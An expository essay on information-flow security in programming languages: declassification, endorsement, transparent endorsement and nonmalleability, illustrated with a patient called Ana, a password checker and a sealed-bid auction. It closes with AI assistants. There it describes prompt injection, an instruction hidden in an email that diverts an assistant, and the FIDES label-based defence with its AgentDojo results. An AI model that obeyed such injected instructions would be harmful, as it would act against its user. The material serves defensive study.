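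The same condition applies to Ana's friend if Ana's policy counts the friend as untrusted. The friend may listen to whatever Ana has decided to say, but if she asks "Is it serious?", Ana may not let the question affect what she says next, so their conversation would not be what most people call confiding.

If Ana labelled everything her friend says as trusted, she would avoid the problem, but the condition would no longer limit the friend, who could steer Ana into revealing the test results, the state of her marriage or anything else. Ana needs a way to accept a particular question without trusting everything else the friend might say.

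Software has the same difficulty with passwords. A login page reveals whether a guess is right. Because the guess comes from an untrusted user, the strict condition rejects even an honest page. For the same reason, it rejects an attack that Myers and colleagues describe, in which the attacker feeds a different secret into the password-matching code. If that secret is 2 or 3, a guess of 0 fails in both cases, but a guess of 2 succeeds in only one and reveals the secret. They note that a typical form of intransitive noninterference accepts this attack, since the information leaves by the permitted route.

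### Accepting a question

To allow such programs, Myers and colleagues add the expression `endorse(e)`, which leaves the value of `e` unchanged but labels it as trusted. A programmer who endorses an untrusted value declares that the security policy would hold whatever that value was.

They illustrate this with the game Battleship. Each player hides ships on a grid, and the players take turns naming a square on the other's grid and learning whether they have hit a ship. The opponent must be able to choose the square but must not be able to use that choice to see more of the grid. In each round, the program endorses the opponent's move, applies it to the secret grid and releases the outcome for that square.

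The resulting guarantee, qualified robustness, keeps the four-run condition but treats each endorsed value as if it could have been anything. Each starting state then has a set of possible runs, and two states look the same if every finished run from one has a matching run from the other.

If Ana endorses the interrogator's choice between her two facts, the version of her with illness G might answer "G" or "normal", and the version with illness H might answer "H" or "normal". These sets of possible answers differ whatever the interrogator does. Since no attack makes the two versions look the same, the program trivially meets the condition.

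Ana can now let her friend choose between hearing the name of the illness and hearing the test results, a choice that delimited release could not express. Ana's program limits the friend to one fact, but qualified robustness does not enforce that limit. A program that released both facts whatever the friend asked would also satisfy qualified robustness. Enough moves in Battleship reveal the whole grid, just as enough questions of the form "Is it A?" reveal Ana's illness.

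The attacker must not control which values get endorsed. Myers and colleagues therefore require a trusted decision for each endorsement and forbid attackers to endorse anything themselves. They reject this program, in which the attacker controls `x`:

```
[•];
if x then y := endorse(z) else skip;
if y then v := declassify(w) else skip
```

If `y` starts as 0 and `z` is 1, the attacker can trigger the release of `w` by setting `x` to 1. For the same reason, Ana should decide which questions are acceptable before the interrogator starts telling her which ones are.

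Treating endorsed values as arbitrary has a side effect. Myers and colleagues give two examples of insecure programs that qualified robustness accepts. This is one of them:

```
[•];
y := y mod 2;
x := endorse(y);
if x > 42 then v := declassify(w) else skip;
if z then v := declassify(w) else skip
```

The attacker controls `z`, so they decide whether the last line releases `w`. The line before it never releases anything, because `x` is always 0 or 1. But the definition treats `x` as if it could be 100, so that line appears able to release `w` under every attack. This hides the real leak, which is a failure of non-occlusion. The check on the program text still rejects the program, because the decision in the last line is untrusted.

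### Measuring the attacker's influence

Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, object that these definitions automatically count a program that never finishes as robust, even if it leaks secrets while it runs. The definitions therefore give no assurance about servers, which run indefinitely. Askarov and Myers also consider the treatment of endorsed values artificial. They instead track the attacker's knowledge during a run, as gradual release does, and consider which other attacks would have had the same effect on that knowledge.

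They call this set of attacks attacker control. The name is slightly misleading because a larger set means that the attacker has less influence. If every possible attack would have produced the same releases, the attacker's choice did not matter. A second set, release control, contains the attacks that fit the run so far and would go on to produce some further release or let the program finish. For each release, robustness requires:

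> release control before the release ⊆ attacker control after the release

Robust declassification requires that all attacks leading to a release lead to the same one. Suppose Ana's blood count is 7, and the interrogator names a number and asks whether her count is above it. He names 5, and she says yes. Any number would have gotten some reply, but only numbers below 7 would have gotten a yes. The exchange fails the requirement because the set of numbers that lead to a yes is smaller than the set that lead to a reply.

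The order of releases now matters. If Ana first tells her friend that the count is 7, the friend can then ask about any number, since the replies add nothing to what she knows. If the friend asks first and Ana gives the exact count a minute later, the exchange is not robust, because the friend's choice of number determined what she learned before then. Earlier definitions of robustness accept both orders, since they apply to the run as a whole. The difference would matter to Ana if someone interrupted the conversation after the first answer.

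To handle endorsement, Askarov and Myers exclude from the comparison any attack that would have supplied a different endorsed value. Once Ana has endorsed the number 5, only attacks that name 5 remain, and all of them receive the answer yes. This avoids the arbitrary values that hid the leak in the program above.

It also makes the scope of an endorsement precise. If Ana endorses the number itself, her friend may have it compared with a second secret, such as her iron level. If she endorses only the answer to the first comparison, a second comparison with the same number fails.

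Many programs should endorse a value only after checking it. Askarov and Myers give the example of a service that must not release new data before a certain time. The requester supplies the time of the request and could get the data early by claiming a later time. The service can prevent this by endorsing the claimed time only if it is no later than the time on the service's own clock.

Ana's rule that her friend may hear the news once her parents know has the same weakness. If Ana relies on the friend's word that they know, the friend controls the release, so Ana should ask her parents. The check must also rest on trusted information. Askarov and Myers reject a program that endorses a value because it matches a second value, if the attacker chose both. Ana would make this mistake if she confirmed the friend's story with someone who had heard it only from the friend.

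Questions can also change what Ana believes. "When did your doctor first admit the mistake?" may leave her thinking there was a mistake, even if she refuses to answer. Askarov and Myers measure this kind of influence with attacker impact, the set of attacks that would have left the same trace on trusted data. A small set means the attacker has great power, because a slightly different attack would have changed the result. Their integrity condition rejects a program that copies an untrusted value into a trusted variable without endorsing it first. It also rejects a program in which an untrusted value determines whether an endorsement happens.

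### Attackers who learn nothing

An attacker who interferes with a program can also learn less than one who only watches it. Chong and Myers call such attacks inept. For example, the attacker might insert a loop that never ends, so that the program stalls before it releases anything.

A definition has to set these attacks aside or it would reject nearly every useful program. Consider one that releases a single secret with no outside influence:

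```
[•];
answer := declassify(illness)
```

If the attacker's code loops forever, all versions of Ana look the same because none of them answers. If the four-run condition counted these versions as indistinguishable, it would require that no other attack could tell them apart either, and the program would fail. Similarly, if an interrogator talked until Ana left the room, it would be a violation for her to tell anyone anything. Myers and colleagues avoid this by applying the condition only when both runs under the first attack finish.

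Even when stalled runs are excluded, comparing other attacks only with the passive attacker can miss an insecure program. Myers and colleagues describe a program that stalls unless the attacker changes a variable. If the attacker does change it, the program either finishes without releasing a secret or releases one, depending on the new value. The program always stalls under the passive attacker, so a condition that compared other attacks only with the passive one would never apply, and the program would pass. The actual condition compares every pair of attacks, so it rejects the program.

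Askarov and Myers also distinguish stalling that only deprives the attacker of information from stalling that reveals some:

```
[•];
while number > count do skip;
reply := 1
```

If the program stops responding, the attacker learns that `number` is greater than the secret `count`. One version of the robust declassification condition assumes that attackers can detect this and rejects the program, while a weaker version ignores such leaks and accepts it. The stricter version fits the interrogator better, because he will notice if Ana stops answering when his questions come close to the truth.

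### Releases that nobody steered

The main limit of robust declassification is that it allows any release the attacker did not influence. The program that releases `illness` passes even if Ana does not want her illness known. The condition also allows Ana to announce her diagnosis unprompted to a whole party, or to post a photograph in which the clinic's letter is legible. Myers and colleagues say that robustness is "not intended to be a complete answer" to whether a release is secure, and suggest combining it with other conditions.

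The examples below assume that Ana has authorised the clinic to send her employer a note saying only "fit" or "unfit", and that her policy treats the clinic's receptionist as trusted but not entitled to release anything.

| Release to the employer | Owner's permission | Limit on content | Robust declassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana hands over her full results after the assistant swaps the envelopes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
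| Ana volunteers the name of her illness | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The receptionist mentions, unprompted, that Ana is unfit | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The assistant ticks the box that makes the clinic send the "unfit" note | Passes | Passes | Fails |

No single test catches all four cases. Only robust declassification catches the assistant who ticks the box, because the note is accurate and authorised but Ana did not control whether it was sent. When Ana volunteers the name of her illness, she fails only the limit on content, which she set herself and can change. The release may be welcome if she has changed her mind, and may not be if she spoke carelessly, but she controlled it in both cases.

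The condition is too strict in other cases because it does not distinguish between kinds of influence. A friend's gentle question, a lie and a threat all influence what Ana reveals, and the strict version rejects all three. Qualified robustness can allow the question, but only if Ana has endorsed it, and the definition does not limit what she may endorse.

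## Accepting information from others: transparent endorsement and nonmalleability

If Ana can endorse anything, she risks her secrets as well as her judgement, because once she accepts an attacker's words as trusted, those words may influence what she releases.

### What, when, where and who

Sabelfeld and Sands suggest that their four dimensions of declassification also apply to endorsement. Suppose a website Ana does not trust sends her a message in which it gives a time for taking her tablets and suggests doubling the dose.

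A "what" policy limits the part of the message she may rely on. The groups that described partial release work here too, except that they now sort untrusted messages instead of secrets. If Ana accepts only the time, two messages belong to the same group when they give the same time. For any messages *m* and *n*, the policy requires:

> if *m* and *n* give the same time, then Ana's trusted decisions are the same after *m* as after *n*.

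Her dose must therefore be the same whether or not a message suggests doubling it. Integrity does not match confidentiality exactly. Li and Zdancewic adapted their downgrading policies to integrity in 2005, and Sabelfeld and Sands note that some differences remained, which depend on whether the program's own code is trusted.

A "when" policy might let Ana rely on a message only after she has verified its digital signature. Policies about computing time carry over less well, because although one could guarantee that a rumour stays untrusted throughout any computation of reasonable length, Sabelfeld and Sands find it hard to see how this would be useful. "Where" policies carry over easily. For example, Ana might accept changes to her treatment only through her doctor, or only during an appointment.

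For the "who" dimension, they propose robust endorsement, under which untrusted data may not influence the decision to endorse. Suppose a letter claims to come from the clinic and gives a number to ring for confirmation. If Ana rings that number and then believes the letter, its writer has influenced her decision to trust it.

The mirror image of robust declassification would keep secrets from influencing the acceptance of untrusted data, which robust endorsement does not do. Sabelfeld and Sands prefer to treat declassification and endorsement alike, since both are privileged and potentially dangerous. Similarly, the check by Myers and colleagues already requires a trusted decision for each endorsement. Cecchetti and colleagues showed in 2017 that the mirror image is also needed.

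### Writing what one cannot read

Earlier systems placed no limit on how secret the endorsed data could be. Cecchetti and colleagues trace several attacks to this gap, all involving an opaque write, in which someone writes data that they cannot read. This is possible because copying or replacing something does not require reading it. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give the example of a UNIX process that may write to a file but not read it. The process can still erase the file's first page and leave the rest. Similarly, the assistant who swapped Ana's sealed envelopes changed what was on her desk without reading it.

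Transparent endorsement is the condition that only information its provider could have read is accepted as trusted. The standard example of why it matters is a password checker:

```
check_password(guess):
    g      := endorse(guess);
    result := (g = password);
    return declassify(result)
```

The endorsement is needed because robust declassification does not let an untrusted guess influence a release. Suppose the programmer has labelled `guess` as secret and untrusted. Any data may flow into such a variable, including the stored password, so another part of the program can, through error or malice, call `check_password(password)`. The checker then compares the password with itself and reports a match, which lets in an attacker who does not know the password. Earlier type systems, which check a program for forbidden flows before it runs, accept every step.

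The same mistake could happen at Ana's clinic. A caller says he is her brother, and the receptionist asks him to name her illness as proof. He answers "the one in her file". The receptionist copies the illness from the file onto a form, compares the form with the file and finds that they match. She has treated the entry on the form as something the caller told her, though he could not have known it.

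The repair is to label `guess` so that its author can read it. An attacker can then no longer copy the stored password into `guess`, because that would reveal the password to him. He has to supply a guess he knows, so he gets in only if he already knows the password or guesses it correctly. The repair does not limit how many guesses he makes.

### View and voice

Cecchetti and colleagues build transparent endorsement into the type system of a small programming language, the Nonmalleable Information Flow Calculus. Each label has a confidentiality part, written here as "secret to *X*", and an integrity part, written here as "backed by *Y*", where *X* and *Y* are parties or combinations of parties. If a bid is secret to "Alice and Bob", neither can open it without the other's agreement, and if it is secret to "Alice or Bob", either can. Data backed by "Alice and Bob" is more trustworthy than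 data backed by only one of them.

To limit how secret the endorsed data may be, a rule must compare secrecy with trustworthiness, and these are measured on different scales. Two operators translate between them:

> voice(secret to *X*) = backed by *X*
>
> view(backed by *Y*) = secret to *Y*

Chong and Myers had used a forerunner of view, an operator that turns the writers of data into readers, to enforce robust declassification. Endorsement needs a corresponding operator, voice.

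Write *C* and *I* for the two parts of a label, *ℓ*′ for the old label, *ℓ* for the new one, and *pc* for the combined label of everything that influenced whether the program reached this line. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to". The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into one that is at least as secret as either and no more trustworthy than either. The central conditions are:

> endorse from *ℓ*′ to *ℓ* only if *I*(*ℓ*′) ⊑ *I*(*ℓ*) ⊔ voice(*C*(*ℓ*′ ⊔ *pc*))
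>
> declassify from *ℓ*′ to *ℓ* only if *C*(*ℓ*′) ⊑ *C*(*ℓ*) ⊔ view(*I*(*ℓ*′ ⊔ *pc*))

Declassification and endorsement may each change only one part of the label. Both require *pc* ⊑ *ℓ*, so an untrusted influence cannot decide whether the downgrade happens. For endorsement, this requirement provides much of the protection of Sabelfeld and Sands's robust endorsement.

In ordinary cases, the two central conditions impose nearly the same requirement, that anyone with enough authority to write the data also has enough authority to read it. Kanniwadi and Myers call a label that meets this requirement "uncompromised."

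In the flawed password checker, the guess is secret to the system and backed by nobody. The endorsement would relabel it as backed by the system, and voice(secret to the system) is also "backed by the system". The rule therefore permits the endorsement only if "backed by nobody" may flow to "backed by the system". The endorsement fails because that flow is not allowed, since data cannot become more trustworthy just by moving.

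In the repaired version, the guess is public and backed by the user. Public data is secret to nobody, so its voice is "backed by nobody". Combining this voice with the new label gives the weaker of the two, "backed by nobody". Data backed by the user may flow there, so the endorsement passes.

### Bob's blind bid

In the second example, Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer whom both trust. Bob wins without seeing Alice's bid, whereas in Chong and Myers's auction he won by getting it opened early.

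1. Alice sends a bid of 100 with the label "secret to Alice and Bob, backed by Alice".
2. The auctioneer endorses it, so that Alice can no longer change it alone, and broadcasts it, still sealed, to both bidders.
3. Bob, who cannot open it, sends in "Alice's bid plus 1" with the label "secret to Alice and Bob, backed by Bob".
4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid.
5. The auctioneer declassifies both bids, 100 and 101, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

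Step 3 is legal because the new bid is as secret as the old one and less trustworthy. Step 5 satisfies robust declassification because both bids are fully trusted by then. The fault is in step 4, where the auctioneer accepts a number as Bob's own bid even though Bob could not have known it. Cryptographers call an encryption scheme malleable if someone can do the same with its messages, turning one encrypted message into another with a related meaning without decrypting the first. Changing a message in this way is called mauling it.

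The typing rule rejects step 4 because the voice of "secret to Alice and Bob" is "backed by Alice and Bob", and Bob's backing alone is weaker than that. The rule would also reject the auctioneer's endorsement of Alice's bid, although she bid first and had nothing to copy, because it depends only on labels, not on the order of events.

The repair makes each bid secret to its own bidder. Alice's bid then may not flow into Bob's, because Bob can read his own bid and would learn hers. The voice of "secret to Bob" is "backed by Bob", so the auctioneer may endorse what Bob sends. Kanniwadi and Myers observe that the original, more restrictive label made the program less secure. It required two people's consent to open a bid, which let Bob handle a secret that he was not allowed to see.

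The rule can also reject honest messages that carry the wrong label. If a stranger sends Ana a letter labelled "secret to Ana, backed by the stranger", she may not endorse it, even though the stranger knew what he wrote. She may endorse the same letter if it is labelled "secret to Ana or the stranger".

The third example is older. Cecchetti and colleagues take it from Wittbold and Johnson, who published it in 1990. In each round, a program picks a random bit *x* and sends it to an agent *H*, who is cleared to see secrets. *H* sends back a number *y*, and the program publishes 0 if *x* matches the last bit of *y* and 1 if it does not. Outsiders don't know *x*, so the published bit should reveal nothing about *y*. But *H* knows *x* and can use it to send out another secret bit, *z*, by choosing *y* to be 0 when *x* and *z* match and 1 when they don't:

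| *x* | *z* | *H* sends *y* | Program publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column always equals *z*. The program must endorse *y* before it can publish anything based on it, and the rule forbids that endorsement because *y* is secret to *H* and nobody vouches for it.

### Why neither condition works alone

Most useful programs contain both declassification and endorsement, and each condition, stated by itself, then rejects some sensible programs. Using the repaired password checker twice shows why.

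Once the checker has endorsed a guess, its answer depends on that guess. This is the intended behavior, but strict robust declassification forbids it. Transparent endorsement requires that secrets have no influence on what an attacker can get endorsed. After the checker rejects the first guess, the attacker tries a different one, so his second guess depends on something the program released about the password. An honest checker therefore violates both conditions. For this reason, Cecchetti and colleagues could prove robust declassification only for programs without endorsement, and transparent endorsement only for programs without declassification.

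Their solution is to let information that has already been downgraded influence later downgrades, while secret and untrusted information still may not. If two attacks lead the program to endorse the same value, they must have the same effect on the next release. If two secrets have led to the same releases, they must give the attacker the same power over the next endorsement. This resembles Askarov and Myers's treatment of endorsement but covers both kinds of downgrade.

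To state the condition exactly, take two secrets and two attacks, which makes four runs. *R*₁₂ is the run with the first secret and the second attack, and the other runs are named in the same way. Cut each run at a moment when it produces something both public and trusted. Write ≈P for "public-equivalent" and ≈T for "trusted-equivalent", "before" for the run up to but not including that moment, and "through" for the run including it. A program satisfies nonmalleable information flow if, for every attacker, every choice of secrets and attacks, and every choice of cuts:

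> (1) if *R*₁₁ ≈T *R*₁₂ and *R*₂₁ ≈T *R*₂₂ before the cut,
> then *R*₁₁ ≈P *R*₂₁ through the cut implies *R*₁₂ ≈P *R*₂₂ through the cut.
>
> (2) if *R*₁₁ ≈P *R*₂₁ and *R*₁₂ ≈P *R*₂₂ before the cut,
> then *R*₁₁ ≈T *R*₁₂ through the cut implies *R*₂₁ ≈T *R*₂₂ through the cut.

The first clause is robust declassification and the second is transparent endorsement, each limited to runs in which the other kind of downgrade has not yet made a difference. Both clauses exclude irrelevant inputs. In the first, these are inept attacks, and in the second, they are secrets that offer the attacker a choice between identical things. The published paper has typographical errors in this definition and in the definition of irrelevant inputs. The copy on Ethan Cecchetti's website corrects both.

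Suppose Ana endorses her friend's question "Is it serious?" and nothing else. Under the first clause, she may answer a different question differently, but she must give the same answer to this one whether her friend asks it over coffee or after pouring her a third glass of wine.

The second clause restricts Ana's reasons for believing people. Suppose Ana would ignore a salesman with a miracle cure if her test results were good, but believe him if they were bad. If she has told nobody her results, this violates the clause, because a secret determines whether the salesman can change her trusted beliefs. The typing rule would reject it too, since the label *pc* would include the secret results. Ana could comply by deciding whether the salesman is reliable before she opens the laboratory's letter. Afterwards, she may apply what she has accepted to her own case, even though her results affect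 how she applies it.

### Four runs

The table below shows how the flawed password checker violates the second clause. Each cell contains the value the checker endorses as the guess.

| Attack | The password is "plum" | The password is "pear" |
|---|---|---|
| Type "plum" | "plum" | "plum" |
| Pass in the stored password | "plum" | "pear" |

If the password is "plum", the two attacks have the same effect on trusted data, but if it is "pear", they have different effects, so the secret changes how much the choice of attack matters. Demonstrating this takes all four runs, because for any three of them, the fourth could have come out in a way that satisfied the clause. Comparing the two attacks when the password is "pear" shows only that an outsider can influence the endorsed guess, as on any login page. Comparing the two passwords under the second attack shows only that a secret value changes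 when the secret does. A violation of the first clause needs four runs for a similar reason. A run is a sequence of observable states that doesn't list what was released, so one has to vary the secret to discover that a release happened and vary the attack to discover whether the attacker controlled it.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call a condition *k*-safety if any violation can be proved from at most *k* unfinished runs, however those runs continue. Noninterference is 2-safety. Cecchetti and colleagues state versions of robust declassification, transparent endorsement and nonmalleable information flow that are 4-safety, and describe them as the first information security conditions shown to be *k*-safety with *k* greater than 2. To be 4-safety, the definitions have to refer to the beginnings of runs. If a condition compares only complete runs, unfinished runs can't prove a violation,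 because two runs that look the same so far may later look different.

### What the type system guarantees

Cecchetti and colleagues first prove that programs that pass their type check satisfy noninterference modulo downgrading. This means that if two runs of a program differ only in a restricted input, either they look the same to an observer without access to that input, or at least one of them downgrades something from the restricted labels to labels the observer can see.

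On its own, this theorem guarantees little more than naive release, because it requires only that some downgrade occur, not that the downgrade account for the difference. The typing rules and the other theorems provide the stronger assurance. The typing rules reject an unmarked copy of a secret even in a program that also declassifies a constant.

One of these concerns data that is both secret and untrusted. A well-typed program never lets such data affect anything an outsider can see or anything that is both public and trusted, even if it contains downgrades. The reason is that neither downgrade can go first:

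| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | May flow anywhere | May be endorsed |
| **Secret** | May be declassified | Neither |

The data can be declassified only if it is trusted, and endorsed only if the attacker could already have read it. Earlier systems let a program endorse such data and then declassify it, which is how both the password and auction attacks worked. A related theorem covers programs that run entirely in a secret or untrusted context, such as inside a branch that depends on a secret. Such programs cannot downgrade anything to a public, trusted label, so they satisfy ordinary noninterference.

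This theorem would have protected Ana from the assistant who swapped her envelopes. The letter in her hand is secret, because he cannot read it, and untrusted, because he may have chosen it, so she may neither hand it to her employer nor rely on it. But the rule is stricter than necessary for a person. Ana could open the envelope, see that it contains the right letter, and hand it over. In the calculus, opening it does not help, because any decision she makes after looking inside is influenced by secret, untrusted data. She has to ask the clinic for a new copy.

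The main theorem is that every program that passes the type check satisfies nonmalleable information flow, whatever downgrades it contains. The theorems about robust declassification and transparent endorsement follow from it. The guarantee holds for every attacker, meaning any group of parties who pool their powers. Ana can therefore apply it to her employer, her friend, or both acting together, without deciding beforehand which to worry about.

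These theorems do not address whether the endorsed information is true. The salesman who lies about a cure knows what he is saying, so his lie is as transparent as the doctor's advice.

### What a stalled program reveals

Programs in the 2017 calculus always finish, so its theorems don't cover what an observer might learn when a program gets stuck. This matters in practice, as when the interrogator notices that Ana has stopped answering. Cecchetti's *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) extends the approach to such leaks. It treats a program's continued progress as information that the program itself can downgrade securely, so that an attacker cannot control what leaks this way. In Ana's case, falling silent would count as a release, and she could decide in advance whether to accept what her silence reveals.

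### Comparing definitions

Researchers have also asked whether these conditions depend too much on the systems for which they were written. In *An epistemic view of security properties*, Balliu, Guanciale and Soloviev (2022) point out that researchers usually define security properties for one model of a system, often designed for the problem at hand, which makes the definitions hard to compare. They use modal logic instead, which extends ordinary logic with operators for ideas such as "the attacker knows that" and "it is possible that".

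Soloviev, Balliu and Guanciale (2023), in *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic*, express confidentiality, integrity, robust declassification and transparent endorsement in modal logic. Some versions count what an observer learns from a program's progress or termination, and others ignore it. They prove their formulations equivalent to standard definitions. Transparent endorsement therefore makes sense as a claim about knowledge and action, apart from any programming language. Because the formulations are equivalent, the logic makes the assumptions behind the standard definitions easier to see but does not strengthen the definitions.

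Kanniwadi and Myers find this treatment fairly complex and think it is unclear whether it extends to nonmalleable information flow. They are promoting a rival approach, but their doubt is consistent with the 2023 paper's abstract, which lists only the two separate conditions and not their combination.

### Attackers who cannot maul

Kanniwadi and Myers now criticise the 2017 definition, which Myers co-wrote, on two grounds. It depends on events that the program records whenever it declassifies or endorses something, so it is partly about how the program is written, not only what it does. It also needs a complicated clause to exclude inept attacks.

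Their replacement comes from cryptography, where researchers compare a real system with an ideal one in which the attacker has fewer powers. If every real attack has an equivalent ideal one, the extra powers are worthless. Applied to a program *p*, nonmalleable information flow becomes:

> for every attacker *A*, there is an attacker *B* who cannot maul, such that *p* behaves the same with *B* as with *A*.

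An attacker who cannot maul data may still replace untrusted data, but only with values he supplies himself. "Behaves the same" covers both the program's trusted outputs and whatever the attacker learns and passes on, and this sameness must hold for every starting state.

The flawed auction fails the nonmalleability condition. Bob wins whatever Alice bids if he can maul her bid, but otherwise he has to choose a number without knowing hers, and she may have bid more.

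Changing the powers of the ideal attacker gives the other conditions:

| Condition | What the ideal attacker may do to untrusted data | Whether he may read public data during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Nothing | No |
| Robust declassification | Nothing | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Replace it with values he supplies | No |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Replace it with values he supplies | Yes |

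Under the definitions in this table, any program that satisfies robust declassification also satisfies nonmalleable information flow, because an attacker who does nothing to untrusted data also does not maul it. The converse is false. The honest password checker satisfies nonmalleable information flow but not robust declassification, since an attacker who changes nothing cannot submit a guess. In the 4-safety versions from 2017, the implication runs the other way, because nonmalleable information flow is the combination of robust declassification and transparent endorsement. Anyone who reads that a program is "robust" therefore needs to know which definition the writer is using.

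Inept attacks no longer need a special clause. Kanniwadi and Myers adapt an example from the 2017 paper, in which `s` is secret, `p` is public, and the attacker controls `u1` and `u2`, which start at 0:

```
if s then p := u1 else p := 1 - u2
```

An attacker who leaves both variables alone sees 0 if `s` is true and 1 if it is false, so he learns the secret. An attacker who sets `u1` to 1 sees 1 in both cases and learns nothing. A simple four-run condition would count this difference as a violation. The new definition does not, because the attacker who only watches already knows `s` and can therefore imitate any attacker who interferes, even one who learns less by interfering.

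The old and new definitions also disagree about an auctioneer who endorses the bids as before but always returns 0. The 2017 definition rejects the program because it records the endorsements of mauled data, while the new definition accepts it because Bob's mauling has no observable effect. For software, the new verdict seems better, because it does not depend on code that makes no difference. It is less obviously right for a person. If Ana came to believe something based on a message that its sender could not have read, but never acted on the belief or mentioned it, the 2017 definition would count the belief itself as a violation and the new one would not.

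Kanniwadi and Myers also prove, more generally, that any attack on a program that passes their type check is equivalent to an attack by someone who can only supply values when the program endorses them and read values when it declassifies them. A programmer who wants to know what attackers can achieve therefore needs to study only the lines that endorse or declassify. The proof covers systems whose parties do not trust one another. Kanniwadi and Myers checked it with the proof assistant Rocq, in about 5,000 lines.

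This is the closest that the computer science comes to describing a boundary that consists of its authorised crossings. The result applies only to programs that obey noninterference apart from these crossings. If it applied to Ana, she could ignore everything other people might do to her and consider only the moments when she accepts or discloses something. But her tired face reveals her illness without her deciding to disclose it, and her friend's mood affects hers without her deciding to accept it.

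The result has two further limits that matter for people. It ignores differences that arise because one run stalls, and Kanniwadi and Myers acknowledge that this makes their notion of equivalence unsuitable for combining secure parts into larger systems. It also assumes that the trust between the parties is fixed before the program starts, and they leave changes in trust during a run to future work. But Ana's trust in her friend grew over years of talking, partly because of what the friend said.

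## How downgrading rules have worked in software and AI agents

Every condition described so far starts from a list of permitted downgrades. The claim about authorised downgrades assumes that someone can write this list before the information flows. Programmers first tried to do this in programs where a compiler could check every line. Since 2025 they have also tried it in assistants built on language models, which choose their actions as they go.

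### A game of poker

Two people can play poker online without a dealer if neither can rig the shuffle or see the other's cards. *Security-Typed Languages for Implementation of Cryptographic Protocols* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2005) implements a protocol for this. Each player secretly chooses a way of reordering the deck, and the shuffled deck combines both reorderings. Encrypting a card corresponds to laying it face down. After the game, the players exchange their keys and reorderings so each can check whether the other cheated.

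Askarov and Sabelfeld wrote the program first in Java and then in Jif, an extension of Java in which programmers label data and the compiler rejects forbidden flows. A player's cards, keys and reordering are secret to that player, so the program must declassify anything that depends on them before the opponent can receive it. The main part of the program does this at 14 places, which fall under the four dimensions of declassification as follows:

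| What the program releases | Places | Who | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data that is public by nature, such as the public half of a signature key | 2 | Anyone for the key, otherwise the player | Setting up | Before the game |
| Signatures, set-up data and encrypted cards | 8 | The player | Setting up, drawing cards, sending messages | Signatures at any time, the rest before the secret keys come out |
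| Whether a decryption succeeded | 1 | The player | Drawing cards | After the player has the card |
| Secret keys and reorderings | 3 | The player | Final check | After the game |

Only the last three releases give away a secret outright. The eight in the second row are harmless if the encryption and signatures are sound, which Jif cannot check.

Jif could control who released something and where, but not when. A program that released the keys too early would show the opponent the player's hand. Askarov and Sabelfeld therefore added a "seal", a marker that can change from closed to open only once. The program opens the seal when it releases the keys, and any later step that requires a closed seal stops with an error. This check happens while the program runs, so a mistake would show up during a game, after the compiler had accepted the code.

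Askarov, then a graduate student, wrote the Java version in about 60 hours. Converting it to Jif took 150 more, and a version that runs each player as a separate process took another 80. These figures exclude the time he spent learning Jif. The finished program had about 4,500 lines, compared with 800 for the largest earlier Jif program that he and Sabelfeld knew of. The labels exposed leaks in the Java version, where errors could reveal what had gone wrong in handling secret data. They also reduced the manual security review to justifying the declassifications.

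The number 14 depends partly on how the programmers described code that Jif did not check. Jif programs can use ordinary Java libraries if someone describes how information flows through them, and the compiler accepts that description without looking at the library. The description of Java's array-copying function was wrong, so a program could copy a secret array into a public one without declassifying anything. Askarov and Sabelfeld also show that a different description of the key generator would remove the need to declassify the public key. They note that the flow would still happen, but Jif would no longer detect it.

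Poker suits this method because its rules settle in advance what each player reveals and when. Logging in to a website is similar. Cecchetti and colleagues adapted a small web service for creating, fetching and deleting shared memos to follow the rules of nonmalleable information flow. Like the repaired password checker, its login check makes one endorsement (of the name and password the visitor sends) and one declassification (of whether the visitor may enter). The example shows that a working service can follow the rules, but a login has only two outcomes, and the programmer knows both in advance.

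### Labels for an assistant

An assistant built on a language model has no such fixed list of outcomes. It receives a request, calls tools that read email or transfer money, and uses the results to choose its next step. The request and the results both reach the model as text, so an instruction hidden in an email can divert it. This is called prompt injection. Filters and warnings make it less likely but do not rule it out. Labels are a firmer defence because ordinary software can check them before each action without relying on the model's judgment.

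According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, the policies of such systems can relax these labels through both endorsement and declassification. FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives each piece of data an integrity label and a list of permitted readers. If Ana and her doctor may read a letter from the clinic, and Ana and her friend may read a dinner invitation, then only Ana may read a message that draws on both. FIDES has two basic rules:

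- The assistant may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if the action depends on trusted data alone.
- It may send information only to people who are all permitted to read it.

Costa and colleagues relate the first rule, used without the second, to robust declassification. Suppose Ana types "Send my test results to my friend". The friend is not on the list of readers, but nothing untrusted influenced the decision, so the system treats her request as intentional. The request then serves as the declassification, and the system does not need to ask her to confirm it.

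If the main model read one untrusted email, every later step would become untrusted, which is label creep again. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name, such as "email 1", and the main model handles the name without seeing the text. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and summarise it. The design also allows a narrow endorsement. If the second model may answer only yes or no to "Does any email ask for a meeting?", an attacker controls at most one bit, and a policy may allow that much influence. Costa and colleagues left this option out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

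They also settled for a weaker guarantee than noninterference. FIDES blocks secret data from flowing directly to the wrong reader, but an outsider who sees which tools the assistant calls may still infer something from its choices. To prevent that, FIDES would have to forbid almost any visible action after the assistant had read a secret, the same kind of restriction that kept Ana from turning down a drink.

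The FIDES tests used AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with OpenAI's GPT-4o when there was no attack. The basic assistant has no mechanism for hiding text.

| Setting | Basic, no rules | Basic, with rules | FIDES, no rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
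| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
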